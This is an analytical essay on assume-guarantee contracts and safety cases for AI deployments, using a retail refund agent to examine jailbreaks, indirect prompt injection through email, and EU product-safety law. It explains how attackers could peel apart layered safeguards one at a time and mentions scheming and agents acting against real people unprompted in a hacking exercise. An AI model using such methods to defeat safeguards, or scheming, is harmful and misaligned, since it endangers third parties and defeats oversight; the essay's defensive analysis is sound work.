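# Hostile users and the limits of assume-guarantee contracts in AI assurance

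## Contracts, environments and the parties to an AI deployment

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. Its assumption lists conditions on the part's surroundings, and its guarantee lists what the part must do whenever those conditions hold. Computer scientists first used such pairs to specify single programs. A Hoare triple, named after C. A. R. Hoare, states that if one property holds before a program runs, another will hold once it has finished. Designers of cars and aircraft adopted the idea because their industries assemble products from subsystems that other firms make. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) trace the need for contracts to errors that manufacturers discovered only when they assembled their suppliers' parts, late in the project and at great expense.

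AI now has its own supply chain, in which one company trains a model and others build products on it. People who work on AI assurance (giving others good grounds to trust a system) have therefore turned to contracts too. But an AI model's environment includes people, and some of them gain by breaking the conditions on which the guarantee rests. The value of a conditional guarantee when such people are present depends on exactly what the contract commits anyone to.

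### What a contract commits a component to

The formal version starts from behaviours. A behaviour is a complete record of one possible run. For an amplifier that might be the voltage going in and the voltage coming out; for an AI agent, a model that acts through other software, it is every message that arrives, every reply and every action. In the account that Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, gives, a component M is simply the set of behaviours it can show, and a property is also a set of behaviours, the acceptable ones. A contract is a pair of properties, (A, G). The environment is everything outside the component that can affect it, and it satisfies the contract's assumption if all its behaviours lie in A. The component meets the contract if every behaviour of M that is consistent with A lies in G:

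M ∩ A ⊆ G

The same condition can be written as M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours that break the assumption. Every run must satisfy the guarantee unless the environment breaks the assumption, in which case the contract places no limits on the run.

People read the assumption A in two ways. In *OCRA*, their paper on a tool for checking contracts, Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta point out that much of the older work treats the pair as an implication, meaning only that if A holds, so does G. In contract-based design, the environment must satisfy A just as the component must satisfy G, and a component does not belong in a design where its surroundings break A. This stricter reading suits a supply chain, where a known company builds the surroundings and can be held responsible for them.

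*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies the definition to agents built on large language models. Its software, ContrAgent, sits between an agent and its tools and checks each tool call (a request to other software, such as a payment system) against contracts that can refer to earlier and later steps. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the guarantee is broken, ContrAgent counts the failure against the agent unless the assumption has already permanently failed, in which case it records a fault in the environment. In live use it blocks the action in either case.

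### Composition and refinement

Incer Romeo works through an example with two amplifiers in series, each with a gain of one to keep the arithmetic simple. Amplifier M₁ has input i and output o, and its contract assumes |i| < 2 and guarantees o = i. Amplifier M₂ takes o as its input, and its contract assumes |o| < 1 and guarantees that its output, o′, equals o. Someone who buys the pair wants a single contract. Since M₁ guarantees o = i, M₂'s assumption that |o| < 1 becomes |i| < 1, which is stricter than M₁'s assumption that |i| < 2. The pair's contract therefore assumes |i| < 1 and guarantees o′ = i. It doesn't mention o, so the buyer doesn't need to know about the voltage between the amplifiers.

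The general rule has the same shape. Each part belongs to the other's environment, so the guarantee of each can do some of the work of meeting the other's assumption. Engineers say that it discharges the assumption. The surroundings of the pair have to supply only what is left over. In symbols, with each guarantee in its widest equivalent form (G ∪ ¬A in place of G), the composite contract is

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G = G₁ ∩ G₂

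The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) in the assumption covers runs in which at least one part breaks its own guarantee, which sound parts never do. Including it lets the designer take both guarantees as given when working out what else the assumption requires.

In the example, responsibility for meeting M₂'s condition moved outwards to whoever supplies i. To remove the condition, a designer would have to build a limiter into M₁ that held |o| below 1 for every input, which would require extra circuitry.

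Buyers also need to know when one part can replace another, which they can judge using an ordering of contracts called refinement. Contract C refines contract C′ if it accepts every environment that C′ accepts and guarantees at least as much there. Benveniste and colleagues call this dominance. An amplifier that delivers o = i for any |i| < 3 can replace M₁ in every circuit without anyone rechecking the circuit. This would be useful for AI because providers replace their models often. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes a future in which a change of model means re-establishing only the contracts it affects, without recertifying the whole product. That would take some care, because a new model can be better at its job and still fail to refine the old contract, for instance if it has also become better at writing attack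 code.

Another operation, the quotient, reverses composition. Given a specification for the whole system and a contract for one part, it yields the least demanding contract for the rest. A company that buys an AI model from a supplier faces this problem, because it knows what its product must do and has to work out what its own software must add.

### Safety cases and why providers promise conditionally

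An engineer can measure whether an amplifier delivers o = i, but nobody has a comparable way to establish M ∩ A ⊆ G for a large AI model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that developers discover such a model's capabilities after training and do not engineer them line by line. The usual substitute for proof is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it (its operational context). The practice arose in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in lists of design rules. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

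Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, including assumptions about how people will use the system, so it is very like the A in an assume-guarantee contract. Safety cases have spread, but critics say they can lend false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think well of them.

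The provider of a general-purpose model has difficulty setting the scope of its promises. Buhl and colleagues expect that the operational context will often be a wide release in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. The provider does not write the products that other companies build on its model, choose their customers or vet the documents those customers feed in. If it promised good behaviour in every such setting, it would have to justify claims about settings it has never seen. If it promises good behaviour only under stated conditions, it has much less to justify, and people closer to the actual use become responsible for meeting those conditions.

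In the method set out in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), developers justify their claims about the deployment setting before they analyse how their AI systems might cause a catastrophe. One sample claim is that companies with fine-tuning access (permission to train the model further for their own purposes) will follow the terms of service. Developers have to support any such assumption with its own argument in the safety case.

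Customers who want to build on a provider's safety argument currently get little to work with. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to build on one in a twelve-week role-play. They acted for an invented robotics company that wanted to write product code with an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. As the component's safety case, they used DeepMind's published argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to work covertly against the people in charge of it. They found objections to the argument that they could not overcome. In the end they narrowed the use, designed their own controls, and replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to invest in more controls and evidence. One small exercise is weak evidence about the industry, but Barrett and colleagues also state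 that customers would benefit from component safety cases and that frontier developers do not supply them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a more basic problem with the DeepMind argument. The outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Until the term is defined, nobody can say which parts belong to the component and which to its environment.

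### The people around a model

The provider is the company that trains a model and serves it to others. The integrator is the business or developer that builds a product on the provider's model, and the user is the person who uses the product. A third-party author writes something the model reads, such as a web page or an invoice, but is neither the user nor the integrator and may not know that the product exists.

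The roles can overlap, as when a provider with its own chat application is also the integrator. What belongs to the environment depends on whose component is in question. Cimatti and colleagues count a component's siblings as part of its environment, along with the outside world. The provider's environment therefore includes both the integrator's software and the users. For the integrator, that software is part of the product, while users and third-party authors remain in the environment.

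A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party hides in content the model reads, hoping the model will act on them. Some safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block harmful ones. Red teaming means paid or authorised attempts to break the safeguards to test them. Clymer and colleagues say that a red team is informative only if it is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people it stands in for.

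Uplift is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. A model that repeats a textbook provides very little. Uplift matters because claims about misuse are often comparative. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) aims to show that a model with its safeguards does not increase the risk of a large-scale harm beyond some threshold.

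When agents break rules on their own initiative, that is a different failure from people being hostile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a hacking exercise in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs without being told to.

### A customer-service agent

Suppose an online retailer builds a customer-service agent on a provider's model. The agent reads and answers customers' email and can issue refunds through the retailer's payment system. The retailer is the integrator and its customers are the users. Anyone else whose words reach the mailbox, such as a courier, a stranger, or the writer of a message that a customer forwards, is a third-party author. The agent's contract has three assumptions and two guarantees.

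- A1: users do not try to defeat the safeguards.
- A2: the integrator uses the model for the purpose it declared.
- A3: text the agent reads is information and not commands.
- G1: the agent gives no substantial help with a serious cyberattack.
- G2: the agent issues no refund outside policy.

G2 protects the retailer's money. A refund is a single event in the record of tool calls, and a checker such as ContrAgent can compare it with a limit before the money moves. But the check covers only the record, so a refund within the limit can still be issued for a parcel that arrived. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a similar case, in which the recorded payment is within budget but the service has charged additional fees.

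G1 protects people who have no dealings with the retailer. Whether it holds depends on uplift, meaning how much a given answer helps a given attacker. A test on tool calls will not establish this, so the evidence has to come from red teaming and other trials.

Composition shows what can be done about each assumption. The retailer controls its own use of the model, so it can take responsibility for A2. It can also make G2 depend less on A3, for instance by setting a refund limit in its payment software that holds whatever the email contains. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* goes further by deriving a deployment's assumptions from guarantees that ship with the modules a developer uses to build the agent's tools.

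No party inside the product can take responsibility for A1, because it is an assumption about the users. Users are not part of the product and come with no guarantee, even if they once ticked a box accepting the terms of use. Like the condition |i| < 1 on the amplifiers, A1 must be met by whoever supplies the input, which for a shop's mailbox is the public.

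## Why a deliberately broken assumption differs from one that fails by chance

Suppose a customer of the online retailer tries to defeat the agent's safeguards. Assumption A1, that users do not try this, is then false, so the contract no longer limits what the agent does in that conversation. The agent could write attack code for that customer and still meet the contract. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A statement of the form "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false, whatever G is.

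Phan-Minh (2021), in *Contract-based Design*, regards it as a major drawback that a contract requires nothing once its assumptions are false. The example is a parking garage run by robot valets. The contract assumes, among other things, how fast the valets can park and fetch cars, and it guarantees a maximum waiting time. If one car gets a flat tyre and its valet falls short of the assumed speed, the assumption is false, and the contract, read strictly, allows all the other valets to abandon their cars too.

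For the retailer, a lot depends on how much of the agent's work counts as a single run. If a run is one conversation, a hostile customer voids the guarantee only for that conversation, but if a run is a year of service, one hostile message voids it for every customer that year. The sensible choice is one conversation, though this works only if nothing one customer writes can affect the agent's dealings with later customers, for instance through long-term memory.

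Even then, the contract doesn't cover conversations in which A1 fails. Suppose the agent handles a million conversations a year, and good evidence shows that G1 (no substantial help with a serious cyberattack) fails about once in a million conversations when A1 holds. If attackers account for one conversation in a thousand, the evidence covers the other 999,000, in which about one failure is expected, but not those 1,000. The year's total could be anywhere from about one failure to about a thousand, and more tests with well-behaved customers won't narrow that range.

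### Blame after a breach

When an assumption is broken, the contract still determines who is at fault. *Building bug-free O-O software*, an introduction to contracts from Eiffel Software, the company behind the Eiffel programming language, uses the example of a flight to Chicago. The airline must get its passenger there, but it owes nothing to someone who turns up late or hasn't paid. Similarly, if one program module calls another without meeting the called module's precondition (Eiffel's word for the assumption), Eiffel Software puts the bug in the calling module.

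That rule is valuable among programmers because the calling module has an author who can repair it, but blaming a hostile customer repairs nothing. The retailer can close the account and, if it can find the customer, sue. But knowing that the customer broke the terms of use does not make the victim of the cyberattack, who never dealt with the retailer, any safer.

Sometimes it is hard even to say which side is to blame. In *Information-Flow Interfaces*, Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2020) study a car's immobiliser, which blocks the ignition unless the right key is present. The secret key must never leak onto the network that connects the car's electronics. In one of their examples, the component passes information about the key to a debugging port, which its guarantee allows. The environment passes information from that port to the engine's control unit, which the assumption allows, and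 the component passes it from there to the network. The key has leaked even though each side kept its terms. Bartocci and colleagues therefore add a third kind of condition to the contract, which the component and its environment must enforce together.

### Helpful, arbitrary and hostile surroundings

In *Interface Theories for Component-Based Design*, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2001) distinguish models that describe how a component behaves in any environment from models that describe what it requires of its environment. They call these requirements an interface. Interface theories use an optimistic test, under which two components are compatible if they work together in at least one environment.

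In an example from Henzinger's lecture slides, a component takes a message from a client program and sends it over a channel, which either acknowledges or refuses it. After a refusal the component tries once more, and after a second refusal it reports failure. The client can receive a report of success but not a report of failure, so two refusals in a row put the client and component into an error state. Henzinger, in *Interface-based Design 3*, calls an environment helpful if it never lets the pair reach such a state, and calls two components compatible if at least one helpful environment exists. The client and component are compatible because a channel that never refuses the same message twice is a helpful environment.

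To find the helpful environments, Henzinger sets up a game. The environment chooses the inputs, the components make their own internal moves, and the environment wins if it avoids the error states forever. Its most general winning strategy becomes the condition that the combined product places on its environment. So the environment plays on the designer's side. This is reasonable when something enforces the condition. In ordinary programming, as Henzinger explains in *What is an Interface?*, the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) does so by rejecting any environment that does not fit the interface. Members of the public who use an AI system go through no such check.

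*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) says that a component implements a contract only if it meets the specification when combined with every environment the contract admits, not just one helpful environment. If an engineer has shown that an amplifier delivers o = i for all |i| < 2, it doesn't matter whether noise or a saboteur chose a signal within that range. The verification already covers every environment that satisfies the assumption, including malicious ones.

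Neither treatment covers an environment containing someone who is looking for a run outside A. One formal answer is to widen A until no run lies outside it. Henzinger's slides mention an older model of this kind, I/O automata, whose components must accept every input in every state and so have no error states. The designer must then establish G for every possible input, and may be able to establish only a weak G. Phan-Minh calls such a contract "underpromising". For example, a garage that allows for one abnormally slow valet has to quote every customer that valet's waiting time. Some less drastic answers let the guarantee change as the assumption fails, and others model the environment as pursuing its own goals, which are neither helpful nor hostile.

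### The argument and its premises

The argument that hostile people defeat a conditional guarantee has four premises:

- The guarantee depends on A.
- A includes claims about how people will behave.
- Some of those people gain by making the claims false.
- The provider often cannot check A or enforce it.

If all of them are true, proof that a model satisfies (A, G) is weak evidence about how the system will behave after release.

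A component may keep working outside its stated conditions, so its guarantee may not really depend on A. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a small program that adds up the distance travelled from a list of GPS readings. The assumption is that each reading sits on its own line and consists of a time, a latitude and a longitude. If an upgraded sensor starts adding the altitude to each line, one of the paper's two versions of the program still gives the right answer, because it ignores whatever follows the third number. But a buyer can't count on this unless somebody has established it, and the contract gives no reason to expect it until that person writes a weaker A that covers the new case.

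A stronger objection is that A should never include claims about people. Eiffel Software's tutorial states that a contract governs the relation between two software modules, not between a module and a human. In slides for a university course on software design, Gotshalks describes an input routine whose precondition is that the person will press a numeric key, and calls this wishful thinking. He recommends an input subsystem that turns unreliable messages from the real world into reliable ones, with contracts applying only behind it.

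This is sound advice for people who draft contracts, but current practice in AI doesn't follow it, as Clymer and colleagues' sample claim about the terms of service shows. Gotshalks's remedy works for keys because a program can tell exactly whether a key is numeric. An AI provider's nearest equivalent is a classifier that tries to tell whether a request is hostile, but two people can send the same words for opposite reasons. A network administrator and an attacker might both ask how to find weaknesses in a company's network. Hostile requests that the classifier misses still reach the model, so the contract still depends on a claim about people, now about how often they will get past the filter.

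The premise that some people gain by breaking A is empirical, and a provider can sometimes rebut it. If ten employees of one firm use an internal tool that can only look up holiday dates, hardly anyone has a motive to break A. Motive also depends on uplift, because an attacker who can get equally good help elsewhere gains little by defeating the safeguards. A motive is much harder to deny in the retailer's case, where breaking the assumptions can produce money.

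The provider could also check A, since it sees every request. Sokolsky and colleagues propose a software monitor that watches the inputs while the program runs, because nobody can confirm an assumption about the environment until the environment is fixed. The specification becomes A ⇒ G together with ¬A ⇒ Alarm. This is an improvement because a breach now produces a warning, and an operator who gets it can stop the program or at least distrust its output.

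Their own example also shows how a monitor can miss a breach. If someone removes the line breaks from the GPS data, the version of the program that coped with altitudes reads everything as one line, takes the first point and ignores the rest. It gives a wrong distance, and no alarm goes off because each number it read is valid. Someone who removes line breaks by accident will hit this case only occasionally, but someone who wants a wrong distance would choose it every time. A service open to the public has the further difficulty that its environment is never fixed, since new customers arrive every day.

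The best objection to the whole argument is that most of it is right but contracts are not to blame. Verification already covers the worst case within the assumption A. If the real environment lies outside A, somebody either chose an A that wasn't credible or, as Cimatti and colleagues would describe it, used the component where it doesn't belong. Damm, Hungar and colleagues, in *Using Contract-based Component Specifications for Virtual Integration Testing and Architecture Design*, treat this as a routine design error. They check the contracts of all the parts against one another before anyone builds the parts, and flag any part that its neighbours would use "out of specification". In their example, a wheel-braking system assumes that its two pedal signals always agree. A designer can check whether the contract of the part supplying those signals guarantees this. The paper reports that such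 checks have drastically reduced late integration errors in industrial projects.

This objection successfully defends contracts in general, but it does little for a provider who has assumed that the public will behave, because the public has no contract for anyone to check in advance. However rigorous the verification is, it covers only what happens when A holds and doesn't help anyone judge whether A is true. For that, the provider needs evidence about people. This is harder to gather than evidence about flat tyres, because people can break an assumption on purpose, while flat tyres are no more common in garages whose contracts assume there won't be any.

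### A fault that someone is looking for

Engineers are used to living with faults that occur at a known rate, so a provider may hope to handle attacks in the same way. Suppose tests show that the retailer's agent gives a seriously harmful answer to one ordinary request in 10,000. The probability that 10,000 such requests produce at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. On average there will be one harmful answer, and the next 10,000 requests will bring one more. Most of them will go to people who did not want them and have no use for them.

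An attacker sends requests until one gets a harmful answer, which takes 10,000 tries on average if the attacker is no luckier than an ordinary customer. Sending that request another 10,000 times can then produce up to 10,000 harmful answers, where ordinary traffic would have produced about one. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the request may not work every time, but if it works a third of the time it still yields more than 3,000. The attacker can also share the request with other people, who then don't have to search for one.

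The figure of 10,000 tries is a guess, because the failure rate describes requests that ordinary customers send, and an attacker can send very different ones. The attacker might need fifty tries or might never succeed. A clean test record has the same limitation. A developer who runs 30,000 requests without a failure can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, but only for requests drawn from the same source as the test. If the fault appears only with messages that nobody but an attacker would write, the test could run for years without finding it.

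A provider can notice thousands of similar requests more easily than faults scattered across thousands of customers, and can then block those requests. How much the attacker gains depends on how long the provider takes to notice and block them.

### Several layers of defence

Providers rarely rely on one safeguard. Suppose the retailer's agent has three: a classifier that checks each request, the model's training to refuse, and another classifier that checks the answer. Each misses 1% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the probability that a harmful request gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

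Without independence, the calculation needs different numbers:

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

Suppose a request that fools the request classifier has an even chance of fooling each of the other two layers. The chance of fooling all three is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, which is 2,500 times as high as one in a million. If every request that fools one layer fools the others too, the chance is one in a hundred, and the other two layers add no protection. Layers that one company built from similar examples could well be fooled by the same requests.

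For an attacker who already holds an input that passes all three layers, the probability of getting through is one. Such inputs can exist even if the layers' misses are independent for ordinary harmful requests, because one request in a million still gets through and people can write far more than a million different messages. The attacker may not need a million tries to find one. If refusals reveal which layer stopped a request, and ways past different layers still work when combined, the attacker can take the layers one at a time, which needs about 300 tries at about a hundred per layer. Providers can hide some of this information by making every refusal look the same.

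An older engineering example shows how independence fails without any shared blind spot. In *Eliminating Inter-Domain Vulnerabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ruchkin, Rao and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must decide when to brake behind another car. It has four sensors: a laser ranger and a speedometer inside the car, and a satellite receiver and a radio link to nearby cars, which an attacker can reach from outside. Reliability engineers often assume that sensors fail at random and independently, and they trust the data from any sensor that hasn't failed. The braking software needs at least half of the sensors to be trustworthy.

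An attacker who controls the two outside sensors has half of the car's four sensors, which the software can tolerate. But the laser ranger does not work in fog, so when fog comes down the car has three sensors left and the attacker controls two of them, a majority. A reliability engineer would see only the loss of one sensor out of four, with enough left. The attacker needs no better equipment than before and only has to know about the effect of fog and wait for it.

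Ruchkin and colleagues also write that most security concerns cannot be confined to a single part and spread across the contracts of most parts, so contracts no longer let engineers build a system piece by piece. For example, an engineer who replaces the laser ranger with a cheaper one that is slightly worse in drizzle changes the odds of an attack through the radio link, even though the link itself is unchanged.

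### The retailer's three assumptions

Of the retailer's three assumptions, A2 (that the integrator uses the model for the purpose it declared) is the hardest to break unnoticed. It concerns one company, which the provider bills, and the provider can compare that company's usage with its declaration. A refund agent that repeatedly asks for intrusion software will stand out. A dishonest integrator can do a lot of damage because it writes the agent's standing instructions and controls all of its traffic, but it has to set up a plausible business first.

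A1 concerns every customer, and any of them can break it by typing a message. But customers leave traces, such as an order history and a payment card, and the retailer can refuse to serve them again. A customer who wants a false refund has an obvious reason to attack, while one who wants help with a cyberattack has little reason to use a shop's refund agent if an easier source is available.

A3, the assumption that the text the agent reads is information and not commands, fails most easily. Anyone with the retailer's email address can break it without having an account, buying anything or agreeing to any terms, and the retailer cannot shut strangers out because the mailbox exists to receive messages from the public. One hostile message is enough, and its author can send the same message to a thousand other shops that use similar agents. Even if each message has only a 1 in 100,000 chance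 of being hostile, a retailer that receives 100,000 messages a year has about a 37% chance that A3 holds for the whole year.

A3 can fail by accident as well as through a deliberate attack. For example, a customer might forward a note in which a warehouse manager tells a colleague to cancel the order and return the money. The note contains a command, and the agent has to work out that it was meant for someone else. A retailer could find accidental failures like this by reading its own mail.

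A refund limit in the payment software caps the retailer's losses from a broken A3. A broken A1 is less common but harder to contain, because the refund limit doesn't restrict the text a customer receives after getting the agent to help with a cyberattack.

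## Foreseeable misuse and deliberate attack in product safety rules

Safety standards and product laws in effect limit what manufacturers can assume about the people who use their products. The assumption A must allow for at least some of the ways people depart from the instructions. A lawnmower maker could prove that its mower never injures anyone by assuming that nobody ever reaches under it while it is running, but no regulator would accept the proof. Industries differ on whether A must also allow for people who mean harm, and recent EU laws have moved toward requiring this.

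### Intended use and predictable misuse

The basic definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. It defines intended use as use in line with the information that comes with a product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A note specifies that this means the behaviour of all types of users, such as children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The definition has hardly changed since the 1999 edition, whose wording appears in *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary.

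Guide 51 covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, across the product's whole life. In contract terms, the assumption A must include both. A supplier cannot narrow A just by printing a warning, because behaviour that the warning turns into misuse stays inside A if people predictably ignore the warning.

Guide 51 defines foreseeable misuse by whether the user's behaviour is predictable. The definition does not mention the user's motive, so it leaves open how to treat someone who breaks a safeguard on purpose.

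### How engineering standards treat deliberate acts

The machinery standard, ISO 12100, has traditionally excluded deliberate harm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2018), a report on cyberattacks that accompanies the standard, states that intentional abuse falls outside the standard's scope and risk assessment, though manufacturers may reasonably consider it. The report discusses machines whose settings technicians can adjust remotely. The ordinary risk assessment covers a technician who sets a dangerous speed by mistake, because that is foreseeable human error, but it doesn't cover a criminal who sets the same speed through the same connection.

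ISO is now revising the standard. The December 2024 draft in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) has a note that excludes misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable, but adds that manufacturers should consider cyberattacks that could affect safety. This is a little awkward, since most cyberattacks are illegal. The wording may change, because *Safety of machinery* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists another draft from July 2026 that was open for comment until 14 September.

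Medical device makers work with a broader rule. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard known as ISO 14971, uses essentially the same definition of foreseeable misuse and adds that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". It also covers risks to data and systems security. A separate usability standard, IEC 62366-1, defines abnormal use as a conscious, intentional act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably prevent by changing the user interface further. Sabotage is one of the standard's examples.

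Abnormal use falls outside the usability standard, but the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, explains that ISO 14971 still covers it if it is foreseeable. Its example is a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator. The technician acts deliberately but presumably does not intend to harm any patient. The institute also suggests that a manufacturer would have to class anything that has happened once as reasonably foreseeable. Taken literally, that would make every published jailbreak foreseeable.

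The car industry sets a different boundary. ISO 21448 (2022) covers driving functions that work as designed but not well enough for the situation, including misuse such as a driver trusting a lane-keeping system too much and no longer watching the road. It excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes attack from misuse and treats both as potentially foreseeable. Its hazard analysis must cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse and malevolent or unauthorised action". If the analysis finds that a malevolent or unauthorised action is foreseeable, a study of the security threats "should" follow. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a manufacturer must consider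 whether an attack is foreseeable but is only advised to study the threats.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adapts this vocabulary. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The mention of other systems matters for agents because they exchange messages with software that strangers run. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

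Article 9 sets out the main duty, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. These systems include listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. When a product is built on someone else's model, the provider is the integrator.

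Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is less clear how much the provider must then do about misuse. The step that requires safety measures refers back to risks identified in intended use, but a later paragraph calls for reducing all the evaluated risks through design as far as technically feasible. The article also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The Act's recitals (the explanatory remarks before its articles) add that measures against foreseeable misuse should not require extra training of the system, though they encourage providers to consider it. This is a large concession for language models, because developers use training to teach them to refuse harmful requests.

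Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, it requires measures against corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err.

A customer who jailbreaks a product doesn't fit neatly into either article. The Act does not define an unauthorised third party, and an account holder is not obviously one, although an integrator whose terms forbid jailbreaks could argue that the customer has exceeded their authorisation.

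Neither article is likely to apply to the online retailer's refund agent, because handling refunds isn't one of the listed high-risk uses. The relevant duties then fall on the company that trained the model, if the model counts as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the company must test such a model adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

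The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance by other means. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. The robustness required depends partly on how the company releases the model. Signatories also have to test models with methods at least as good as those realistic misusers would have.

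Under the Code, a signatory has to plan for a jailbreak whether it counts as misuse or attack. But the Code does not quantify "sufficiently", and the commitment covers only systemic risks. The four that the Code specifies for every signatory are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The retailer's G1 (no substantial help with a serious cyberattack) falls at least partly within this list, but its G2 (no refund outside policy) falls outside it.

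### Other EU laws, and what applies by December 2026

KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, explains in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* that the Machinery Directive of 2006 already requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse. The Machinery Regulation, which will replace the directive, keeps this duty and extends it to deliberate attacks. Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, control systems must withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Safety-critical software and data also need adequate protection against accidental or intentional corruption. The 2018 guidance left a criminal who remotely changes a machine's speed outside the risk assessment, but the regulation requires manufacturers to consider such attacks.

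The General Product Safety Regulation sets a milder requirement for consumer products. A safety assessment must consider whether a product has the cybersecurity features it needs to protect it against outside influences, including malicious third parties, that could affect its safety.

The Cyber Resilience Act focuses on attackers throughout. It covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. The manufacturer must base its risk assessment on the intended purpose and the reasonably foreseeable use, release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and limit the points at which an attacker can get in. It must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability. Many AI products are hosted services, though, and the Act generally doesn't cover a service on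 a company's own servers unless a connected product depends on it.

All of these laws aim to prevent harm, while the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, governs compensation afterwards. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. One example in the recitals is a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. But the victim must prove the defect, sometimes with the help of legal presumptions. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data.

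The dates are spread over almost four years:

| Law | What it requires on misuse or attack | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Assessment of protection against malicious third parties | Since 13 December 2024 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, mitigation, incident reports | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
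| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 24-hour warning of exploited vulnerabilities | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | No reduction of liability because a third party contributed | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Articles 9 and 15 | From 2 December 2027 |
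| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Secure design, no known exploitable vulnerabilities | From 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Articles 9 and 15 | From 2 August 2028 |

The original dates for the high-risk AI rules started with 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). At the end of 2026, developers of the largest models have a duty to plan for attackers, but Articles 9 and 15 do not yet bind the integrators who build high-risk products on those models.

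### Four cases

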